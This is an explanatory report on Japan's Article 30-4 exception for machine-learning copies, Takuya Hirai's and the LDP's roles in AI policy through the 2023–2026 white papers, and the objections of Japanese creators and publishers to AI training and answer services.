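# Takuya Hirai on generative AI, copyright and training data

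## Japan's copyright exception for machine learning, and Hirai's role in AI policy

In 2018, Japan's parliament added Article 30-4 to the Copyright Act. It lets anyone use other people's works without permission, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy what the works express. Developers of generative AI now rely on it to train their models on books, articles, images and songs, and many creators and publishers object.

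Takuya Hirai's role in AI policy comes from the posts he has held. A Diet member for the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), he was the first head of the government's Digital Agency and has led the party's Headquarters for the Promotion of a Digital Society. An AI project team within the headquarters wrote the LDP's AI white papers of 2023 and 2024. Hirai's colleague Masaaki Taira chaired the team, so the white papers do not necessarily express Hirai's own views.

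### Why training makes copies

Copyright gives an author control over certain acts, the oldest of which is reproduction, but it does not stop anyone from reading a book or learning from it. In the Copyright Research and Information Center's English translation of the Act, *Copyright Law of Japan* (2026), reproduction covers physical replication by printing, photography, recording or any other method, which is broad enough to include a file on a hard disk.

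Training a model involves many such files. Somebody has to gather the texts or images, convert them into a usable form and feed them to the software, and WIPR's *Is Japan Still A Machine Learning Paradise* points out that works can be copied at each step. Tatsuhiro Ueno, a professor of law at Waseda University, explains in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* that this copying can infringe copyright even when it all happens inside one company. So the legal question arises before the model has produced anything. Without an exception, a developer would need permission from the owner of every protected work in the data set, which may contain millions.

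Ueno sat on the subcommittee that wrote the General Understanding, the non-binding guidance of March 2024 named in his paper's title, and he favours a wide exception. His account is a good guide to the text and history of the rule, but it gives only one side on the points his colleagues contested.

### What Article 30-4 permits

The provision has an opening test, three listed cases and a closing condition.

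Under the opening test, a person may use a work for a non-enjoyment purpose, meaning that they aim neither to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it nor to let someone else enjoy them. The wording echoes the Act's definition of a work as a creative expression of thoughts or sentiments. For example, someone who counts how often each word occurs in a novel is not enjoying it in this sense, as someone reading it for the story would be. The work may be used "in any way", but only as far as the purpose requires.

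The first listed case is using works in tests to develop technology for recording or otherwise using them, as when an engineer records the same film repeatedly to try out a new recorder. The second is data analysis, the one that matters for AI. The Act defines it as extracting, comparing, classifying or otherwise statistically analysing the language, sounds, images or other elements of a large number of works or a large volume of data. The third covers other computer processing in which no person perceives what the work expresses, but not running a computer program. The article also covers any other use that passes the opening test. Ueno gives the example of reverse engineering, or taking a program apart to find out how it works, and says nobody disputes that the article covers it.

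The text of Article 30-4 does not limit the exception to universities or non-profit bodies. This looks deliberate, because the same part of the Act restricts copying by libraries to non-commercial activities and excludes commercially run schools from the exception for teaching. In *The Flexible Copyright Exception for 'Non-Enjoyment' Purposes* (2021), Ueno describes Article 30-4 as covering commercial data mining. The article also does not require companies that train models under it to pay copyright owners, whereas textbook publishers must pay compensation for what they reprint, as must people who use works commercially in examination questions.

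A closing proviso withdraws the exception where the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, given the nature or purpose of the work and the circumstances of the use. The Act attaches the same wording to several other exceptions and gives no examples here. Lawyers agree on one example, a database that its maker has organised for data analysis and is selling for that use. Copying it for analysis without paying deprives the maker of a sale. It is much less clear what else the proviso covers.

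If a firm downloads a million photographs from the open web to train a program that sorts pictures by subject, it is reproducing them and needs an exception. Its purpose is a non-enjoyment one because it does not want the photographs for their own sake and the program will not show them to anyone. Extracting features from the images is data analysis under the Act. The firm may charge for the program. If it had taken the photographs from a database of the kind just described, however, the proviso would apply and it would need a licence.

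A generative model fits this pattern less well because people read, look at or listen to its output. The 2024 General Understanding treats most training as data analysis but excludes cases where the developer also intends the model to reproduce original expression from the training works.

### From the 2009 rule to the 2018 amendment

Japan had an exception for data analysis before Article 30-4, which the Diet first enacted in 2009 as Article 47-7. According to Ueno, this made Japan the first country with an exception for text and data mining, the usual international name for this kind of analysis. The United Kingdom followed in 2014, Germany in 2017, the European Union with a directive in 2019 and Singapore in 2021.

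Article 47-7 was narrower. It allowed people only to record works on a storage medium and adapt them, and only for computer analysis. Its proviso was also narrower, excluding only databases compiled for people who carry out data analysis.

Japanese lawyers and officials had also been debating since 2007 whether the Act should have a general clause on exceptions instead of a long list of specific ones that new technology kept outgrowing. In 2018 the Diet settled on three "flexible" provisions, Articles 30-4, 47-4 and 47-5, which took effect in 2019. They are looser than the old list but differ widely from American fair use, under which a court weighs each case on its facts. Article 30-4 absorbed the data-analysis rule and widened it. Analysis no longer had to be done by computer, and the permitted acts now included transferring works and transmitting them to the public, so one organisation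 can in principle compile a data set and pass it to another for analysis.

In an April 2017 report, the Copyright Subdivision of the Council for Cultural Affairs, which advises on copyright policy, put non-enjoyment uses in a "first layer" of acts that do not normally harm the copyright owner. Presumably the reasoning was that owners earn their money from people who read, watch or listen, and a machine that counts words does not reduce that audience. The upper house committee handling the bill attached a resolution, dated 17 May 2018, that acts covered by the existing exceptions should stay covered. Ueno cites this history to argue that the proviso should apply only exceptionally. For acts that were already lawful under Article 47-7, he would basically confine it to databases made for analysis. Another copyright scholar, Yasuyuki Echi, disagrees.

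The official examples from those years were modest. In 2019 the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, published an explanation of the new provisions that included a service that analyses past case reports to recommend a medical treatment and shows the doctor the passages it relied on. Commentary on the Act gave plagiarism detection as a similar example. Both fall under a related provision, Article 47-5, which allows a service to display small portions of works alongside its results. Neither service produces anything that competes with the works it analyses, whereas an image generator may compete with illustrators.

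A committee under the government's Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters took up the copyright status of AI-generated material in December 2016 and reported in March 2017, more than a year before the Diet passed Article 30-4. But officials had not yet seen the kind of generative AI that spread from around 2023, when debate over the article intensified.

The phrase "machine learning paradise" is Ueno's own. He has urged Japan to make use of its exception since 2016, and he published a column under the title "Machine-Learning Paradise" in September 2017. The label therefore first described the 2009 rule; the 2018 amendment only made it fit better. He gives four reasons for considering the Japanese exception more robust than those elsewhere:

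- It does not restrict who may carry out the analysis or for what purpose.
- Copyright owners cannot opt out.
- It does not limit the kinds of act it permits.
- It does not require the user to have had lawful access to the work or to start from a lawful copy.

Creators find the rule hard to accept mainly because of the second and fourth. An illustrator cannot take pictures outside Article 30-4 just by posting a notice that forbids AI training. Ueno meant "paradise" as a recommendation, but an opponent could equally use the same list to argue against the rule.

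### Training and output

The exception covers only the training stage. Ueno stresses that it does not excuse infringement by what a model later produces. To infringe, the output must be similar to an earlier work and depend on that work, the same tests that apply to a picture drawn by hand.

Similarity in copyright law means shared expression, so shared facts, ideas or artistic style do not count. Ueno takes the standard from a 2001 Supreme Court decision, which requires that the essential expressive features of the earlier work be directly perceptible in the new one. A generated picture in a living painter's style is therefore not legally similar to the painter's work merely because anyone would recognise the style, but it may well be if it repeats the composition and figures of a particular painting.

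Dependence means that the new work draws on the earlier one. Two people who write the same tune independently do not infringe each other's rights, and a composer who once heard a song but has completely forgotten it may also escape liability. This requirement is awkward to apply when a model was trained on a vast number of works and its user has seen only a few of them.

The committee that reported in March 2017 had already collected the arguments on dependence. If courts never found dependence in AI output, anyone could hide copying by passing a work through a model, or by pretending to have used one. Some contributors therefore thought it enough that the work had been in the training data, so that the case would turn on similarity. Others argued that a trained model holds numerical parameters, not the works themselves, and that when a work survives only in that abstracted form, the model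 is using ideas that copyright does not protect. They also worried that if mere access were enough, the defence of independent creation would no longer work. The 2024 General Understanding mostly favoured presuming dependence where the work was in the training data.

The two stages often involve different people. A developer may train a model lawfully, and a user may then prompt it to produce an infringing picture. A complaint that "AI copied my work" can refer to either stage, and in Japan the legal answer may well depend on which one is meant.

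### Hirai's offices

According to the profile *HIRAI Takuya*, from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, Hirai joined the advertising company Dentsu in 1980 and became chief executive of Nishinippon Broadcasting in 1987. He won a seat in the House of Representatives in June 2000 as an independent and joined the LDP that December. He chaired the party's special committee on IT strategy from 2009, and the party reappointed him in 2013.

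Hirai entered the cabinet in October 2018 with several portfolios, including information technology and intellectual property strategy. The upper-house committee had dealt with the copyright bill five months earlier, so his holding the intellectual property portfolio does not show that he helped write Article 30-4.

He returned to the cabinet in 2020 to prepare the Digital Agency. The Prime Minister's Office dates this appointment to October, but *デジタル庁発足；「DX」から「デジ道」へ* (2021), an IPSJ Magazine column on the agency's launch, puts it in September. The agency opened on 1 September 2021 with Hirai as its first minister. He held that post for about a month, until the cabinet changed on 4 October. The next day he attended the handover to his successor, Karen Makishima, which the Digital Agency recorded in *The Minister for Digital Transformation Retirement Ceremony and Inauguration Ceremony were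 held* (2021).

According to a slide deck on taroyamada.jp (2022), the party's digital headquarters began as a committee set up in 2001, later became the IT strategy committee that Hirai chaired, then a special committee in 2019, and took its present form in September 2020. Hirai also led a "Digital Nation Special Committee" from October 2019, apparently the 2019 body under another English name.

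The exact dates of Hirai's time as head of the headquarters are unclear, as is the name of the present head. An undated speaker biography, TEAMZ's *平井 卓也*, gives him the post and credits him with nine election victories, so it dates from after the general election of October 2024. A notice from the cryptocurrency exchange bitbank, *平将明議員、高市内閣下で引き続きAI・Web3の担当者に*, reports that Taira became acting head and chair of the AI and web3 subcommittee under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who took office in October 2025. The subcommittee issued the Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* in April 2026.

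The headquarters gathers outside views, writes its proposals up as an LDP policy paper and presents them to the prime minister or the responsible minister. The paper has no legal force, and ministries still have to turn any part they accept into policy or a bill. In 2021, for example, a subcommittee held twelve hearings, mostly with technology companies, and the headquarters took its proposal to Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga on 25 May, according to a second deck on taroyamada.jp (2022).

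More recent papers have gone to the digital minister, who was Taira himself in May 2025 (Digital Agency, *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"*, 2025) and Hisashi Matsumoto a year later (Digital Agency, *Received a Proposal on "Digital Nippon 2026" from the Liberal Democratic Party*, 2026). The Liberal Democratic Party's *デジタル・ニッポン2023* (2023) credits this yearly series with helping to bring about the basic law on cybersecurity and the Digital Agency. That is the party's view of its own influence, and neither example concerns copyright. The Agency for Cultural Affairs and its advisory council interpret copyright law.

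## What Hirai and the LDP white papers say about copyright

No statement by Hirai about Article 30-4, AI training or payment to creators is readily available, even from the visit of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the LDP in April 2023 or the row over OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 in autumn 2025, the two occasions most likely to have prompted one. He may well have mentioned the subject in a Diet committee or a video, so this is not evidence that he lacks a view. The existing documents on the subject come from party bodies and his colleagues.

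Hirai's closest documented link to any of the white papers dates from May 2023. The Liberal Democratic Party notice *AI/web3PT proposes to Prime Minister Kishida to formulate a national strategy* (2023) names him as head of the party's digital headquarters and Taira as chair of two project teams under it, one for AI and one for web3 (services built on blockchains). On 9 May the teams presented their proposals to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida at his official residence.

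Taira's website carries a draft of the Liberal Democratic Party's AI white paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), dated 30 March and marked "strictly confidential". Four lawyers and a McKinsey consultant helped the AI project team sort out the issues and write the text. Hirai's name does not appear in the draft.

### The 2023 white paper

The draft runs to 19 pages and gives intellectual property two sentences and one recommendation, at the end of a passage about speeding up deregulation. The team noted that people were debating how to interpret intellectual property law for generative AI. It called this a different problem from government regulation, and suggested guidelines that would encourage the technology, prevent abuse and help Japan's content industry to grow. (One sentence literally proposes to prevent curbs on abuse. This must be a slip, since the recommendation below it has the sensible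 version.)

The recommendation is only to "consider" such guidelines, and it does not name a ministry responsible for doing so. The draft does not mention Article 30-4 or contain the word "copyright".

The team treated the dispute as one about interpretation, which let it leave the 2018 text alone without having to defend it. If the only question is how to read the Act, the Agency for Cultural Affairs can answer it, subject to the courts, and the Diet does not need to act. The General Understanding, which followed a year later, was roughly the kind of guidance the team had suggested. It is unclear whether the suggestion influenced it, since creators and developers were both pressing for clarity by then.

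The team did not oppose all new legislation. It wanted the government to examine legal controls on AI to address serious human rights violations, national security and interference in democratic processes. It also warned that the risks of choosing a framework completely unlike those of Europe and the United States would eventually outweigh the benefits. It did not apply that warning to copyright, although Japan, unlike the European Union, gave copyright owners no way to opt out of commercial data analysis.

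The choice of speakers may help explain the emphasis. The team held seven hearings between 3 February and 23 March 2023. It heard from the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency, AI researchers, a lawyer and companies such as Microsoft Japan, Preferred Networks and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. It did not hear from a publisher, a creators' organisation or the Agency for Cultural Affairs. One team member, the lawmaker Ken Akamatsu, is a manga artist, but the draft does not attribute any view to him.

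### A division of labour inside the party

The brevity may also be because another LDP body was responsible for copyright. The party's separate Intellectual Property Strategy Research Commission, which has a subcommittee on digital content, made its own proposal in 2023. On 29 May that year, the office of LDP lawmaker Taro Yamada presented the proposal in a slide deck whose title translates as "Copyright and the Future of Japanese Content".

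Yamada had taken up AI directly twelve days earlier. Taro Yamada's office's *AIを巡る問題、日本はどうなる* (2023) is a deck on generative AI, copyright and the debate in other countries. It begins with that year's revision of the Copyright Act, which had three parts:

- a new procedure for using works when nobody can establish whether the owner consents
- permission to transmit works online for certain legislative and administrative purposes
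- changes to how courts calculate damages, mainly with piracy in mind

None of the three concerns AI training, even though lawmakers revised the Copyright Act in the spring when ChatGPT dominated the news.

The digital headquarters' own yearly papers had yet another focus. *Digital Nippon 2023*, issued a week after the visit to Kishida, is subtitled "Basic Plan for Government Transformation". Its opening chapters deal with productivity, business built on shared data, online services for citizens and how the government buys software. The Digital Agency described the 2025 edition in similarly broad terms, as a report on the ideal form of Japan's digital policy. It is therefore risky to infer from the headquarters' early output that it was indifferent to creators. An account of the LDP's 2023 copyright policy also has to cover the intellectual property commission, which Hirai did not speak for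 as head of the digital headquarters.

### The competitiveness argument

The 2023 team did make a case that favours a permissive rule, but in the chapters on data and industry. The case began with evidence that Japan was behind. In the Swiss business school IMD's 2022 digital competitiveness ranking, Japan came 29th out of 63 countries, and it came last on items including the use of data. Japanese authors accounted for 1.5% of the papers submitted to a leading computer vision conference, compared with 45% for China and 21% for the United States. About 21% of Japanese companies had adopted AI, compared with 44% of American ones.

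The team expected the gap to widen by itself. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind services like ChatGPT, depend more on computing power and data than earlier AI did. Whoever already has money, data and staff can therefore build a better model, which presumably brings in more of all three.

Users of foreign image generators complained that they could not get the pictures of Japan they wanted, because the models were trained on too little Japanese material. The team argued that the whole economy could suffer if AI worked less well for anything connected with Japan. It wanted Japanese material to make up a larger share of the training data for both foreign and domestic models. It also wanted the government to lead the creation of Japanese text collections and to provide government records in a form that models could use.

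Government records aside, it is hard to see how a developer could follow this advice on a large scale without something like Article 30-4. A statutory exception also tells the company in advance that ordinary data analysis is lawful, whereas a developer relying on American fair use may have to wait for a court. (The proviso makes this certainty less than complete.)

The team preferred guidelines to new statutes because it thought that legislation alone could not keep up with such fast-moving technology, and that officials could revise guidelines as uses changed. But a guideline cannot take away a permission that the Act grants, so guidelines are of limited help to an illustrator who wants the right to refuse, even if they suit the developer well.

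The argument is also a weaker case for Japanese developers than it first appears. Many of the experts the team consulted agreed that Japan could not easily build a competitive foundation model in the short term with domestic resources alone, so the team recommended actively using foreign platforms while continuing to invest at home. Article 30-4 applies regardless of a developer's nationality, so a foreign company that trains in Japan can rely on it too. Japanese users would still benefit if a foreign model understood Japan better, but the people whose works improved it might not, and the draft contains no proposal to pay them.

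### Copyright as a safety problem, 2024–2025

The same project team produced the next edition, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024*, on 11 April 2024. The team called its first paper the "Big Bang" of AI in Japan and adopted the goal of making Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world.

The 2024 white paper gave copyright its own heading, unlike the previous year's. It was the last of four in the chapter on safety, after governance, disinformation and further safety measures. Research, infrastructure and wider use of AI were in a separate chapter on competitiveness. Copyright had been a marginal topic under deregulation a year earlier and was now listed among the risks. The General Understanding had come out less than four weeks before, so the team had an official reading of Article 30-4, which it had lacked in 2023.

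Members of the team's working group also drafted a "Responsible AI Promotion Basic Act", which the party's AI and web3 subcommittee later described as the foundation of the AI Act that Japan adopted in 2025. Article 16 of the AI Act, a framework law, provides for the government to investigate problems, give companies guidance and ask them for information. The party soon wanted to use the AI Act in copyright disputes, although it is not a copyright statute.

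### Taira, Kiuchi and Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, and videos with Japanese anime characters soon flooded the app. On 6 October the Cabinet Office urged the company to prevent copyright infringement, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for intellectual property strategy, disclosed the request four days later and promised to keep responding to intellectual property concerns, "taking into account the situation of businesses that use AI".

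Taira, then digital minister, was more specific. The Japan Times (2025) reports that he said on a TBS television programme that Sunday, 12 October, that the government had asked OpenAI to change from an opt-out to an opt-in model. The company would then have to ask owners before using their characters, instead of leaving owners to ask it not to. Taira also called for a mechanism to compensate owners when their characters appear on the platform, and said the government had asked for a way to have content deleted.

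This was probably not a retreat from Article 30-4, because the complaint was about finished videos, which the training exception does not cover. Where those videos copy a protected character, the law already requires something close to opt-in. Taira's reported remarks leave open whether OpenAI should also have asked permission before training on the anime.

The minister endorsed compensation on television, at least for characters. The project team he chaired had not raised the idea in its 2023 draft. He was speaking as a minister about a government request, so his remarks should not be attributed to Hirai or to the digital headquarters.

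### The 2026 white paper

By the time of the next paper, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), Taira was back in party work as chair of the AI and web3 subcommittee. An annex to the English edition lists 26 meetings of the subcommittee and the digital headquarters between October 2025 and April 2026. Hirai appears in neither the annex nor the list of outside experts who worked on the paper. Two of those experts, the lawyers Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura, had also helped with the 2023 paper.

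This time the agenda included creators' interests. On 26 February the Cabinet Office briefed the lawmakers on the Principle Code, the government's voluntary disclosure code for AI companies, and TikTok Japan reported on the video generator Seedance 2.0. On 16 April the lawmakers heard from the Japan Academic Association for Copyright Clearance, the head of the publishing platform note and a group of associations concerned about AI imitations of voices. The April session came rather late, since the subcommittee met to compile the paper a week afterwards. The Liberal Democratic Party's Japanese text is dated 19 May 2026. MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026) reports that the party released it as part of that year's "Digital Nippon" package.

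The part called "AI for Creators" begins with a foreign company's video generator that had spread content resembling famous Japanese works. The subcommittee did not name it, and both Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0 would fit. It wrote that requests from the government or the LDP had brought some improvement from foreign operators, and acknowledged that few Japanese businesses had enforced their rights in court. It then addressed four proposals to named ministries, which the 2023 team had not done for intellectual property:

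- Where a service frequently generates infringing output, the Cabinet Office should ask the provider to prevent it and to report on its training data. It should then use its powers of guidance and advice under the AI Act.
- The Cabinet Office and the Agency for Cultural Affairs should run research and trials on licensing, including model contracts and technical means of dividing up the payments.
- The same two bodies should find out what prevents individual rights holders from enforcing their rights, and consider remedies.
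- The Cabinet Office, the Justice Ministry and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry should make it known that an unauthorised AI imitation of a performer's voice can violate the right of publicity, roughly a person's control over the commercial use of their identity. They should also discuss whether new legislation is necessary.

The first proposal could let creators see training data, but only after a service has produced a lot of infringing material. It would not help an illustrator who suspects that a model copied her work but cannot point to infringing output. Its effectiveness also depends on companies cooperating. In a later chapter, the subcommittee asked the Cabinet Office to consider stronger measures, including penalties, against operators that ignore requests under Article 16 in bad faith.

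Here the party had moved some distance from its 2023 position. The subcommittee now criticised the habit of waiting for serious harm before starting work on a law, and wanted legislators to update statutes continuously. But it was discussing AI regulation in general. The chapter on creators does not mention Article 30-4, and it raises the possibility of new legislation only in the passage on voices. The chapter also does not repeat Taira's call for opt-in, even though the subcommittee was his own.

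The subcommittee's main offer to creators is licensing. It argued that an endless conflict of "copyright holders vs. AI operators" would hollow out both industries, and that enforcement and licensing support each other. It also pointed out that understaffed studios could use generative AI for some of their work.

Article 30-4 complicates licensing because it already lets developers do most training for free. A developer might still pay for a database that the proviso protects, for material behind a paywall, for permission to generate recognisable characters, or for training in a country with stricter rules. The subcommittee did not explain which of these it had in mind. It cited a growing number of licence deals alongside frequent lawsuits abroad, and the lawsuits are presumably part of the reason for the deals. The subcommittee admitted that Japan has had few such lawsuits, so its third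 proposal may matter more to the success of licensing than the model contracts do.

The industrial case for free training data had changed as well. The subcommittee no longer thought it was enough for Japan to have its own general-purpose model, and put its hopes in robots and specialised systems that learn from the know-how of factories, hospitals and care homes. Its list of obstacles to collecting data for robots included scattered company records, a lack of common standards, and worries about privacy law, unfair competition law and trade secrets, but not copyright. Article 30-4 still matters to Japanese industry because language and image models need books and pictures, but the sector the party now had the most hope for seems to depend on it much less.

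## What creators and publishers object to

Many creators and publishers object to how AI companies use their work. They have four complaints, which people often merge in public debate. Developers train on works without consent, they do not pay, their models imitate a creator's style, and AI search services answer questions so fully that readers skip the original article. These complaints call for different remedies, and neither a levy on AI companies nor a right to refuse would by itself give illustrators both payment and control over the use of their work.

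### Early complaints and the 2024 consultation

In a slide deck of 29 March 2023, Taro Yamada's office collected anonymous messages about image generators. One artist resented that a model might be learning what makes particular characters distinctive by training on the artist's own pictures. Others complained that AI users could post a picture within seconds while the artists behind the training data got nothing. But some messages defended AI. One writer understood why illustrators disliked the practice but thought protest was pointless as long as the practice was lawful. Another opposed any permission system for training and wanted to ban only the unauthorised use of AI to redraw someone else's picture.

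The organised groups had their main chance to respond when the Agency for Cultural Affairs consulted on a draft of the General Understanding. The consultation ran from 23 January to 12 February 2024, according to the software information centre SOFTIC (2024). The Agency's summary, *「AIと著作権に関する考え方について」（素案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見* (2024), has more than 250 numbered entries, each with the sender and a reply. It names organisations and lists everyone else as "individual". The Agency included only the main points, so the number of entries on a subject is a poor guide to how many people cared about it.

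Both rights holders and technology companies gave mixed responses to the draft. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association, Universal Music and the AI developer Preferred Networks found it useful. Google and the electronics industry association JEITA thought it was premature. The music rights society JASRAC complained that the draft often set out both sides of a question and so did not make the law more predictable.

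They disagreed more clearly about legislation. JASRAC, the newspaper association and the commercial broadcasters wanted the government to start a full review soon, including possible new legislation. Meta and the software industry group BSA considered the present law sufficient. Three associations of book, magazine and digital publishers made a milder request, asking the government not to favour users' convenience over authors' rights when interpreting or changing the law.

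In its comments on the draft (2024), the Japan Actors Union wanted either a separate AI law or a substantial rewrite of the Copyright Act. It argued that nobody can show whether a use unreasonably harms a copyright owner until after the use, so the Act should make developers settle the question beforehand.

A consultation on the 2024 intellectual property plan opened two weeks later. It drew 3,106 comments, about 90% of them on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *「知的財産推進計画2024」の策定に向けた意見募集の結果概要* (2024).

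### Training without consent

This complaint is about training itself, regardless of what the model later produces. At the second meeting of the *AI時代の知的財産権検討会* (2023), a government hearing on 18 October, a committee member asked JASRAC whether it would still worry about training if the output neither resembled nor depended on any existing work. JASRAC replied that rights holders should have a choice even then. It rejected the Agency's approach of treating training as basically unproblematic and dealing with infringement at the output stage.

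JASRAC wanted new rules. Besides a choice over training, it asked the government to consider making developers record and disclose the works they use. It also wanted the law to presume that output depends on a work in the training data, or to put the burden of disproving this on the AI company. (It had a separate request, for penalties against people who falsely claim to be the author of AI output.)

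Other groups made similar demands in 2024, as the Agency's summary shows:

- A council of music organisations wanted rights holders to have a choice at least over commercial training.
- The visual artists' society JASPAR asked for a right to opt out of commercial training, by amending the law if interpretation could not provide it.
- The Japan Cartoonists Association, which represents manga artists, asked for a system that respects an owner's wish not to have works used for training, and for simple technology to carry it out.
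- A campaign group on creators and AI argued that even training a general image model involves a purpose of enjoyment, so that Article 30-4 does not apply and developers already need permission.

The last of these is an ambitious new reading of the present law. The Agency answered that the test concerns enjoyment of the work being copied, not of a picture the model later generates. It also did not interpret the article as containing an opt-out.

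JEITA, in *AIと著作権に関する考え方について（素案）に対する意見* (2024), wanted training and output to be treated strictly separately, and training to count as infringement only in very limited circumstances. Otherwise, it argued, events after a model's release could make the earlier training unlawful, and retraining is difficult. At the October 2023 hearing, a committee member from the AI company ABEJA had said that owners sometimes agree to the use of their data and later change their minds, and that developers cannot afford to retrain a model each time.

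The draft did offer owners some help. A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, to stay away. If a site blocked AI crawlers and its owner seemed likely to sell a database for analysis in future, the draft suggested that copying the site anyway could fall under the proviso. The newspaper association welcomed this as a partial limit on unauthorised collection, and the publishers' associations supported it. 新経済連盟 (JANE), an internet business association, also welcomed the mention of robots.txt and believed that many developers already respected it.

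JEITA objected that sites also block crawlers to reduce server load or to keep unimportant pages out of search results, so a block is weak evidence of plans to sell data. It also questioned how a developer could infringe rights in a database that does not exist yet, and doubted that newspaper archives would always qualify for protection as databases, which depends on a creative selection or arrangement of the contents.

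Blocking crawlers is of limited use to individual creators. The Japan Intellectual Property Association, whose members are mostly companies' intellectual property staff, pointed out at the hearing that the person running a website often does not own the works on it. A site that blocks all crawlers also disappears from search engines. JASRAC saw the same problem with technical measures, because songwriters often leave distribution of their music to others.

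Copyright owners also object to training on pirated copies, because they did not agree even to the first upload. The publisher Shinchosha asked for legal changes or other measures to stop developers from knowingly training on such copies. JEITA answered that developers cannot reliably tell which copies are pirated, and that any duty to act on an owner's warning should apply only to later training. It also argued that training for a non-enjoyment purpose does not harm the interests copyright protects, even if the copy is pirated. This argument follows the logic of Article 30-4 but is unlikely to persuade a publisher that spends money fighting piracy.

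The demand for disclosure continued after the General Understanding came out. In December 2025 the government consulted for a week on guidelines for developing and using AI. The Cabinet Office's *「ＡＩ指針（案）」に対する意見募集の結果概要* (2025) records 377 comments, 69 of them from organisations. Some respondents wanted effective protection for intellectual property, including transparency about training data. Others warned that identifying the owner of every item in a huge data set would hold back innovation, and wanted to leave the matter to companies. The Principle Code of 2026 calls for disclosure but does not require it.

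### Payment

The complaint about payment also concerns training, though newspapers apply it to answer services too. The newspaper association told the Agency that anyone using news content should get permission and pay, and that it could not accept free-riding by AI companies. It was not convinced that the draft guidance would slow Japanese AI development, since developers could buy licences.

Publishers with large archives have data to sell. Shinchosha, for instance, hoped that contracts to supply data for analysis would bring money back to authors. JASRAC told the October 2023 hearing that songwriters are in a weaker position, because they can hardly negotiate one by one with AI developers and usually do not own the recordings a developer would want. JASRAC knew of no collecting society that had made a payment scheme work without a legal right to support it, so it asked the government to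 look at the law as well as at ways of sharing revenue.

Industry was more receptive to this complaint than to the one about consent, as long as payment came through the market. JANE urged the government to help build a licensing market through soft law (non-binding rules) and guidance on Article 30-4. It described a cycle in which good content improves AI and creators share in the value. The Japan Intellectual Property Association thought licensing was most promising for fine-tuning. A model trained further on one artist's works is more likely to reproduce them, so its developer has a reason to buy a licence.

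Not everyone on the creators' side trusts automatic payment. A committee member named Sadoshima, who runs an agency for creators, warned the hearing that a system for tracing AI output back to its influences could also be used against human artists. New artists typically start out heavily influenced by someone else and take years to find their own style. Sadoshima feared that they too might owe money to whoever had influenced them.

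The legal scholar Satoshi Narihara, in *生成 AI とメディアのエコシステム構築に向けた法的課題* (2025), also doubts that a levy would work. Someone would have to find out which works developers had used and divide the money fairly, and each creator would probably receive little. Narihara prefers contracts, but acknowledges that developers in Japan have less reason to sign them than American developers do, because they have less reason to fear lawsuits.

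### Imitation of style

Creators here object to the output, but because copyright does not protect style, their legal arguments have mostly been about training. JASRAC asked the Agency to state that the proviso applies when large numbers of AI works in a similar style replace demand for a particular creator. The developer would then have needed permission to train, even if no single output infringed anyone's copyright. The council of music organisations and a federation of visual artists' groups made similar arguments.

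This would have been a new reading of the current law. Some members of the Agency's subcommittee were open to it, but most were not. The Agency repeatedly gave the majority's reason in its replies, which was that the proviso protects a copyright owner's interest in actual expression, and a style is not expression. JASPAR had asked for the law to be changed if it could not cover such cases.

The majority view in the draft favoured JEITA, but JEITA argued that the draft should not present the minority view as reasonable. It said that view contradicted the principle of treating AI the same as human creators, who may imitate a style freely. It also objected on practical grounds that a developer cannot know how much demand there is for a particular artist. JANE asked for concrete examples of where style ends and protected expression begins, because the distinction matters so much. The Agency replied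 that this has always depended on the individual case.

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan said that someone using a model cannot tell whether it has borrowed an idea or copied expression. Even when the borrowing is lawful, a writer who presents another author's idea as original may seriously damage their career.

The argument about lost demand has had slightly more success in the United States. Narihara describes a June 2025 ruling in a case that authors brought against Meta over their books. The federal court in California accepted that a mass of competing AI text could count against fair use, but Meta won because the authors had not produced evidence of such harm. Narihara thinks the same question could arise under the proviso.

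The row over Sora 2 was mainly about recognisable characters, so it did not turn on style.

### Answers that replace the article

Newspapers have their own complaint about services that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer questions from recent news. It is mainly about the output, although the services must also copy articles beforehand to search them. In the 2024 consultation, the newspaper association said that many AI answers reproduced more than the small portions Article 47-5 allows, and told the companies responsible to correct this quickly.

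The association returned to the subject in a statement of 17 July 2024, which Narihara quotes. An ordinary search engine directs readers to an article, whereas the new AI services give them its contents. The association feared that readers would settle for the answer and stop visiting news sites. It also raised competition law, because a publisher can hardly withhold articles from a dominant search company without risking a lower place in the results. This complaint relies largely on existing law, and the association would prefer a licence.

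Developers mostly asked where the limits were. Preferred Networks asked whether a summary drawn from many articles might make only minor use of each one. The Agency would not commit itself, but said courts would consider factors such as the amount and proportion of each work shown. JEITA wanted the guidance to make clear that its warning covered only copying works so that a service could reproduce them in answers, not ordinary training. JANE asked for examples of technical safeguards, and the Agency suggested filters that stop a service from repeating the expression in its sources.

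In August 2025 three newspapers sued the American answer service Perplexity. The Yomiuri Shimbun's companies in Tokyo, Osaka and western Japan accused it of copying articles from their website and sending users answers that resembled the articles. They asked for an end to the copying, deletion of the copies, and damages. The Asahi Shimbun and Nikkei sued later that month in the Tokyo District Court. They also made a claim under unfair competition law, alleging that Perplexity had cited them as the source of false statements. Narihara, whose account runs to September 2025, reports no ruling in either case.

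Some publishers have chosen to sell their news instead. Kyodo News signed a contract with Google in March 2025 and began supplying current news for answers in the Gemini app the following month. Narihara describes the deal as covering this use, not training. The lawsuits also focus on answers, so even a clear win for the newspapers might not settle whether a developer may train a model on their articles.

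## How the 2024 guidance drew the line, and what remains disputed

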